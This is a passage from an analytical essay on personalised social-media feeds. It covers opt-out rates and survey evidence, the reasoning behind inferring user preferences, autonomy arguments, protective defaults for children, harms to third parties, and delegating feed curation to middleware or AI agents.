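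Meta offers partial controls. People can adjust which topics appear in their feeds, and those who haven't linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts can use the AI there without affecting Facebook or Instagram. Meta also promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to show people advertisements, but its announcement includes no such promise about posts and videos. If Lena asks the assistant how to stop dieting, the promise covers advertisements for diet pills but doesn't clearly cover the crash-diet plan in her feed.

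Meta is right that many people expect their activity to shape what they see, and a chat can be a better guide to someone's interests than watch time. But people tell an assistant things they would never post or search for in public, often while still working out what they think. A question is also as ambiguous as a video watched to the end. Lena may ask about a political party because she can't stand it.

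It would help to separate instructions to the feed from conversations with the assistant. When Lena types "fewer diet videos, but keep the baking" into a control for her feed, she is asking the company to use her words for ranking. When she asks the assistant for a low-calorie loaf recipe, it can give her one without passing anything to the feed. So if she has to give up the assistant to keep her chats out of the feed, that loss is avoidable. The company could keep her chats from affecting the feed and put a button under the answer that adds baking to it.

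The same question will become more pressing with assistants that act for people and handle far more of their lives than a chatbot does. Meta has made privacy a selling point of its assistant, Muse, which *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) calls a major shift for a company built on using customers' data. Before Muse launched in the UK in November 2026, the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. Including the wider public matters because Lena's sister can tell an assistant a great deal about Lena, and no setting in Lena's account controls what her sister types.

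## Whether individual choice is enough

Most feed controls do nothing until somebody uses them. In a survey across six countries, about one in five people said they would choose a feed without personalised recommendations. The few available figures on how many people actually do so are far lower. This gap has several possible explanations besides people liking personalised feeds when the choice is real.

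### Who says they would opt out

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then asked people in October and November 2022 which kind of social media feed they would choose if they could.

| Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
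| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Content in random order | 19.4% |
| "I don't know" | 24.7% |

Among people who expressed a view, 25.7% chose the random feed. This may understate the demand for non-profiling feeds, because platforms usually offer the newest or most popular posts instead of random ones. Someone who wanted her friends' posts in chronological order had no suitable answer. But respondents didn't have to use the feed they chose, and some who picked the random one might change their minds after a day with it.

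Demand barely differed between platforms, ranging from 16.1% for the short-video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook. The published results don't support the "substantial differences between platforms" reported in an earlier summary of the survey by Starke, Helberger and colleagues, in *Exploring Algorithmic Contestation*.

The researchers also looked at which people were more likely to choose the random feed and reported the results as odds ratios. A 25.7% chance means odds of 0.257 ÷ 0.743, or about 0.35. An odds ratio of 0.43 cuts these odds to 0.15, or a 13% chance. The table applies each ratio to a person who starts at 25.7%.

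| One point higher on the survey's scale for | Odds ratio | New chance of choosing the random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liking automatic recommendations | 0.43 | 13% |
| Trust in social media | 0.85 | 23% |
| Awareness of how recommendations work | 1.17 | 29% |
| Concern about privacy | 1.20 | 29% |

Older people and those who used social media less were also more likely to choose it. Germans were the most likely to choose it, and Brazilians the least.

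After controlling for other factors, the researchers did not find that people who thought social media harmed health, democracy or relationships were more likely to opt out. One possible reason is that people who worry about misinformation can't stop it from spreading by changing their own feeds.

Campaigners have found more discontent by asking about behavioural profiling. The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed* reports a poll in which 55% of respondents expressed significant discomfort with it, and 77% of those in Ireland wanted it off by default. But people who are uncomfortable with profiling may still be unwilling to give up the recommendations it produces.

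### How many people actually do

Twitter made its algorithmic timeline the default in 2016. Some of its keenest users protested loudly, but the company put the opt-out rate in the "low single digits", according to Fortune's *Twitter's feed is no longer live* (2016).

Newer figures are hard to find. The largest platforms in the EU have had to offer non-profiling feeds since 2023, but they don't appear to have published how many people use them. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have been able to make a lasting choice since January 2026, which Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* describes as "unprecedented control". No Dutch opt-out rate seems to be public either, and Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the option. Since 2022, China has required companies to let people switch off algorithmic recommendations, so Chinese platforms should have several years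 of figures too.

The use of other controls gives a rough idea of how many people might opt out. TikTok told the EU that 2,619,937 people there were filtering keywords or hashtags in March 2025, according to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). That was about 1.5% of the app's monthly users in the EU, who numbered about 170 million in the first half of that year, going by the figures in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

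Documents from the lawsuits show similar numbers for TikTok's time tools. Between January 2024 and January 2025, about 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% had turned on sleep reminders, while 77% to 91% had daily screen-time reminders, which TikTok had switched on by default. These figures come mainly from experts working for the people suing TikTok, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to respond.

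### Does a low opt-out rate show what people prefer?

Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* states that users "mostly hate" chronological feeds. An argument from low opt-out rates to a conclusion like this needs several premises:

1. Few people opt out of personalised feeds.
2. Most of the others know that they could.
3. Switching would take them little effort.
4. They would not simply have stayed with whichever feed they were given first.
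5. The alternative is about as good as a feed without profiling can be.
6. They have thought the choice worth making.
7. So most people prefer personalised feeds.

Many people don't know what they can change. TikTok found that only 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites earlier research in which fewer than half of users in Germany, Britain and the United States knew that algorithms curated their feeds, though awareness may have grown since.

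The effort needed to change settings also matters. One of the experts counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's time settings, and EDRi counted seven to get recommendations without profiling in YouTube's Android app.

The fourth premise doesn't account for the effect of defaults. Many of the 77% to 91% of TikTok users with daily reminders had probably never thought about the setting, so keeping it doesn't prove that they liked it.

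DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the usefulness of a completely non-personalised feed "quite debatable". That may be true of the feeds platforms have built. But when someone tries YouTube's blank home page and returns to the personalised feed, we learn little about what she would think of a well-made list of popular videos.

Finally, Lena might slightly prefer a chronological feed but have better things to do than look at settings, even if the switch were one tap away. It's reasonable for her to ignore a small improvement, and doing so doesn't show that she prefers the current feed.

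The opt-out rate alone reveals little about how many users want a non-profiling feed. Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 users could both have a rate of 2%. In the first, only 20 people want such a feed, and all of them switch. In the second, 400 would prefer one if it were good, but only 160 of them know about the option, 80 of those think the version on offer is good enough, and 20 of those get round to switching.

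The conclusion could still be true. The six-country survey removed the effort and the default, and 55.9% of people chose one of the two personalised feeds. Given a fair choice, more people would probably pick personalisation than random posts. But 19.4% chose random posts, about ten times the 2% opt-out rate in the example, so a company that treats 2% as the true demand could be neglecting a large minority.

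People also refuse much more often when asked directly. Most internet users in the EU refused to let their personal data be used for advertising in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported by Euronews (2026). Many websites ask every visitor for this permission, whereas people usually have to look for a feed setting. The comparison is imperfect, because most people lose nothing they value when they refuse targeted advertisements.

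### Telling the explanations apart

A company could test each explanation by changing one thing for a random group of users and leaving everyone else alone.

| Possible explanation | What the company could change | What would happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know | Tell them plainly that the option exists | More people switch |
| Switching is too much effort | Put the switch on the feed itself | More people who already knew about it switch |
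| People keep the default | Start some new users on each feed | Most stay with the feed they started on |
| The alternative is poor | Improve it for some of those who try it | Fewer go back |
| Settings aren't worth their attention | Ask once, with two equal buttons | Many choose the alternative and keep it |
| People prefer personalisation | Any of these | Few switch, and most who do go back |

Several explanations may be true at once, so the size of each effect matters. The company would also need to publish how many people return to the personalised feed and how soon. A 5% opt-out rate could mean that 5% tried the alternative and stayed, or that 50% tried it and nearly all switched back.

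The Netherlands and Belgium already offer something close to an experiment, because Meta made the choice lasting and easier to find in the Netherlands but apparently not in Belgium. If, for example, opt-outs rose from 1% to 5% in the Netherlands and from 1% to 1.5% in Belgium, the 3.5-point difference between the increases would be a rough estimate of the effect of the Dutch changes. Some of that difference might come from news coverage of the court case, which told Dutch users that the option existed.

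Meta could make a better comparison within the Netherlands, because the 4% of users who got the new design late saw the same news as everyone else. If Meta chose them more or less at random, comparing them with the other 96% would show the effect of the design alone. Meta probably already has the records to do this.

### The argument from autonomy

Some reasons for giving people control don't depend on how many use it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that people need control over recommendations to be their authentic selves. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people spontaneously want from what they want to want. A smoker trying to quit wants a cigarette, but on reflection would rather not want it. In Frankfurt's view, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

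Recommender systems rely mostly on people's behaviour, which doesn't show what desires they endorse. For example, Lena finishes a dieting video even though she has asked for fewer of them. Brown concludes that such systems steer people away from what they want on reflection, and that a better system would have to ask them what that is.

Authenticity also requires people to understand themselves, and Brown thinks recommendations can help. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. But people can also misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative religious content and decides that she must be behaving like a conservative. She distances herself from her family, but the app was responding to her neighbourhood. So Brown wants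 recommenders to explain their choices as well as take instructions.

Brown acknowledges the serious objection that users often don't wish to express their preferences. He cites a review by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, who found that many people see no value in using the controls they have. Brown replies that this applies only to existing controls, such as "See fewer posts like this", and not to more ambitious ones, such as a recommender people can talk to.

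This reply is partly persuasive, because YouTube's "Not interested" button made little difference in Mozilla's test, so people who ignored it lost little. But a recommender that holds conversations could require more of Lena's attention than a button does, and we don't yet know whether most people would make the effort.

Another reply is that someone can endorse their own desire not to manage a feed. Lena may have thought about it and decided to spend her attention on her children. Respecting her autonomy then means leaving her alone while making sure she can step in when it matters to her. It also means someone else has to choose a decent default for her.

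Brown also warns that if House had controlled every recommendation, she might never have seen the playlist that made her think. He suggests that the app could tell users what it has noticed, for example that they often engage with content popular with LGBTQ+ people, and ask whether they want more. That would be useful to some, but the message could expose someone who shares a screen with her family. A person who has refused profiling shouldn't get it, because the app would have to profile her to write it. She may miss a chance of self-discovery as a result, but that can't be avoided.

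### Safety that doesn't depend on settings

A safeguard that people have to turn on protects only those who do. If an app gives 10,000 people trouble sleeping and 1.8% of them use its sleep reminder, the highest rate in TikTok's figures, the reminder can help at most 180 of them. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who doubt that policies aimed at individual behaviour can solve problems such as obesity and climate change. Solove has similar doubts about privacy consent.

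Regulators could instead set rules for the design of feeds, as the European Commission would under its preliminary findings against TikTok. The objection is that this would replace users' judgment with officials'. A person who has thought about it and likes a fast, endless, highly personalised feed might lose it because other people can't stop using it.

This objection is strongest when the rule depends on a contested idea of what is good for people. The Dutch governing parties have promised to seek a European ban on "addictive, polarising and antidemocratic" algorithms. Responding to the plan, the Rathenau Instituut's *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* (2026), a paper from a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, separates three things the ban could target:

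- **Content.** Much polarising speech is legal, and European human rights law protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs. A ban on it would violate freedom of expression.
- **Effects on users.** Researchers struggle to prove that a particular change to an algorithm makes a particular group more polarised, partly because only the platforms have the data.
- **Design.** Rules about how algorithms rank posts could reduce harm while protecting free expression, so the institute prefers these.

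Even with a design rule, someone must decide which design is better. The Rathenau Instituut warns that anyone who wants to ban ranking by engagement must also consider what would replace it, since every alternative has drawbacks, some of them unknown. It suggests asking platforms which alternatives they have considered or tested, and why they rejected them.

Users have little say over ranking now. A handful of companies decide how most feeds work, so a design rule often replaces a company's judgment rather than a user's. Leaving companies alone therefore doesn't leave the choice to users. Officials can still be wrong, and their mistakes would affect every platform at once.

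Rules also differ in how much choice they leave people, since Lena can reverse a default but not a ban. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, the research centre behind *Measuring Risk*, recommends combining meaningful choices with protective defaults. For adults whose choices mainly affect themselves, this seems right, and a regulator should need much stronger evidence to impose a ban than to set a default.

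### Children

The case for relying on settings is weakest for children. An internal TikTok document in the American lawsuits states that minors lack the "executive function" (the mental ability to plan and resist impulses) to control their screen time. TikTok's studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Only 0.62% of minors had turned on TikTok's videos that suggest taking a break. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature.

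Companies don't always know whether such features help the few people who use them. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, YouTube teams acknowledged in 2025 that they didn't know whether break and bedtime reminders worked, because they hadn't looked closely.

According to EU Reporter, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines would give children the most protective settings available by default. This is a sensible starting point, but children can be protected from harmful design and still have some choices. A ten-year-old can choose between videos about football and dinosaurs, and a seventeen-year-old who will soon have an adult's account needs some practice managing one.

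### Harm to other people

Lena's settings control only what she sees. In *Scrollend naar de stembus* ("Scrolling to the ballot box"), a study of foreign interference in elections, the Rathenau Instituut compares recommendation algorithms to a megaphone because they decide which voices get louder. If a false video about a candidate reaches 980 of 1,000 voters, the 20 who opted out still have to live with the election result. Similarly, someone facing a wave of abuse can hide the posts from herself but not from her colleagues.

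Other people's feeds also affect what appears in Lena's. If 98% of viewers have feeds ranked by engagement, creators will make videos that do well in those feeds, and Lena will see the same angry videos from the accounts she follows, just in chronological order.

The usual defence of personal choice, that people may take risks with their own time and attention, doesn't cover these harms. Regulators still need evidence that a design causes harm and that changing it would reduce the harm without restricting lawful speech too much. The harms don't entitle them to suppress whatever they consider divisive. The X experiments on partisan hostility are a good model, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. Platforms run many such tests internally, and the Rathenau Instituut wants them to share the results.

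### Letting someone else choose the feed

If Lena doesn't want to manage her feed and doesn't trust the company or the government to do it, she could delegate the job to "middleware", independent services that rank or filter posts on an existing platform. Brown discusses this proposal by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Lena might pick a filter from a group of universities that vouches for the reliability of news sources. Bluesky's user-built feeds already work somewhat like this. The Rathenau Instituut wants the EU to require large platforms to open up to such services, possibly through the planned Digital Fairness Act.

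Delegation saves attention because Lena makes one decision instead of hundreds, but she has to know whom to trust. The curator of a feed called "Calm News" could take money to promote certain outlets, or rank by engagement as the platform does. Independent audits would help, as would a rule that curators disclose who pays them. Even so, most people might never choose a curator and would stay with the platform's default feed.

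Someone also has to pay the curator. Suppose a curator spends €30,000 a month on staff and €0.50 per user on computing. With 20,000 users, each costs it €2 a month, and with 200,000, each costs €0.65. Large curators would have an advantage, and a few might come to dominate the market as the platforms do now. Some people couldn't afford a subscription, while advertising would give the curator the same reason the platforms have to keep people watching.

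Access to data is the hardest problem. A curator can't rank posts it can't see, but Lena's feed includes photos that her sister shared only with friends. Her sister never agreed to show them to a company Lena picked. One solution is for the curator to send its ranking rules to Lena's phone, which applies them without sending anything back. This protects her sister, but the platform still chooses which posts to send to the phone.

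AI agents could go further by searching several platforms on Lena's behalf and bringing her only what she asked for. Brown cites a proposal by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar for agents that act as an "attention guardian". Such an agent would need to know a lot about her, so if a company ran it on its own servers, that company might end up monitoring her instead of the platform.

A platform could also discourage delegation by making outside feeds load slowly or removing comments from them. The no-degradation requirement should apply here too, because Lena would lose functions that work well with another company's ranking. Outside feeds could help regulators enforce the requirement. If a small non-profit can build a good feed from the platform's posts without profiling anyone, the platform will find it hard to argue that it can't improve its own poor alternative.
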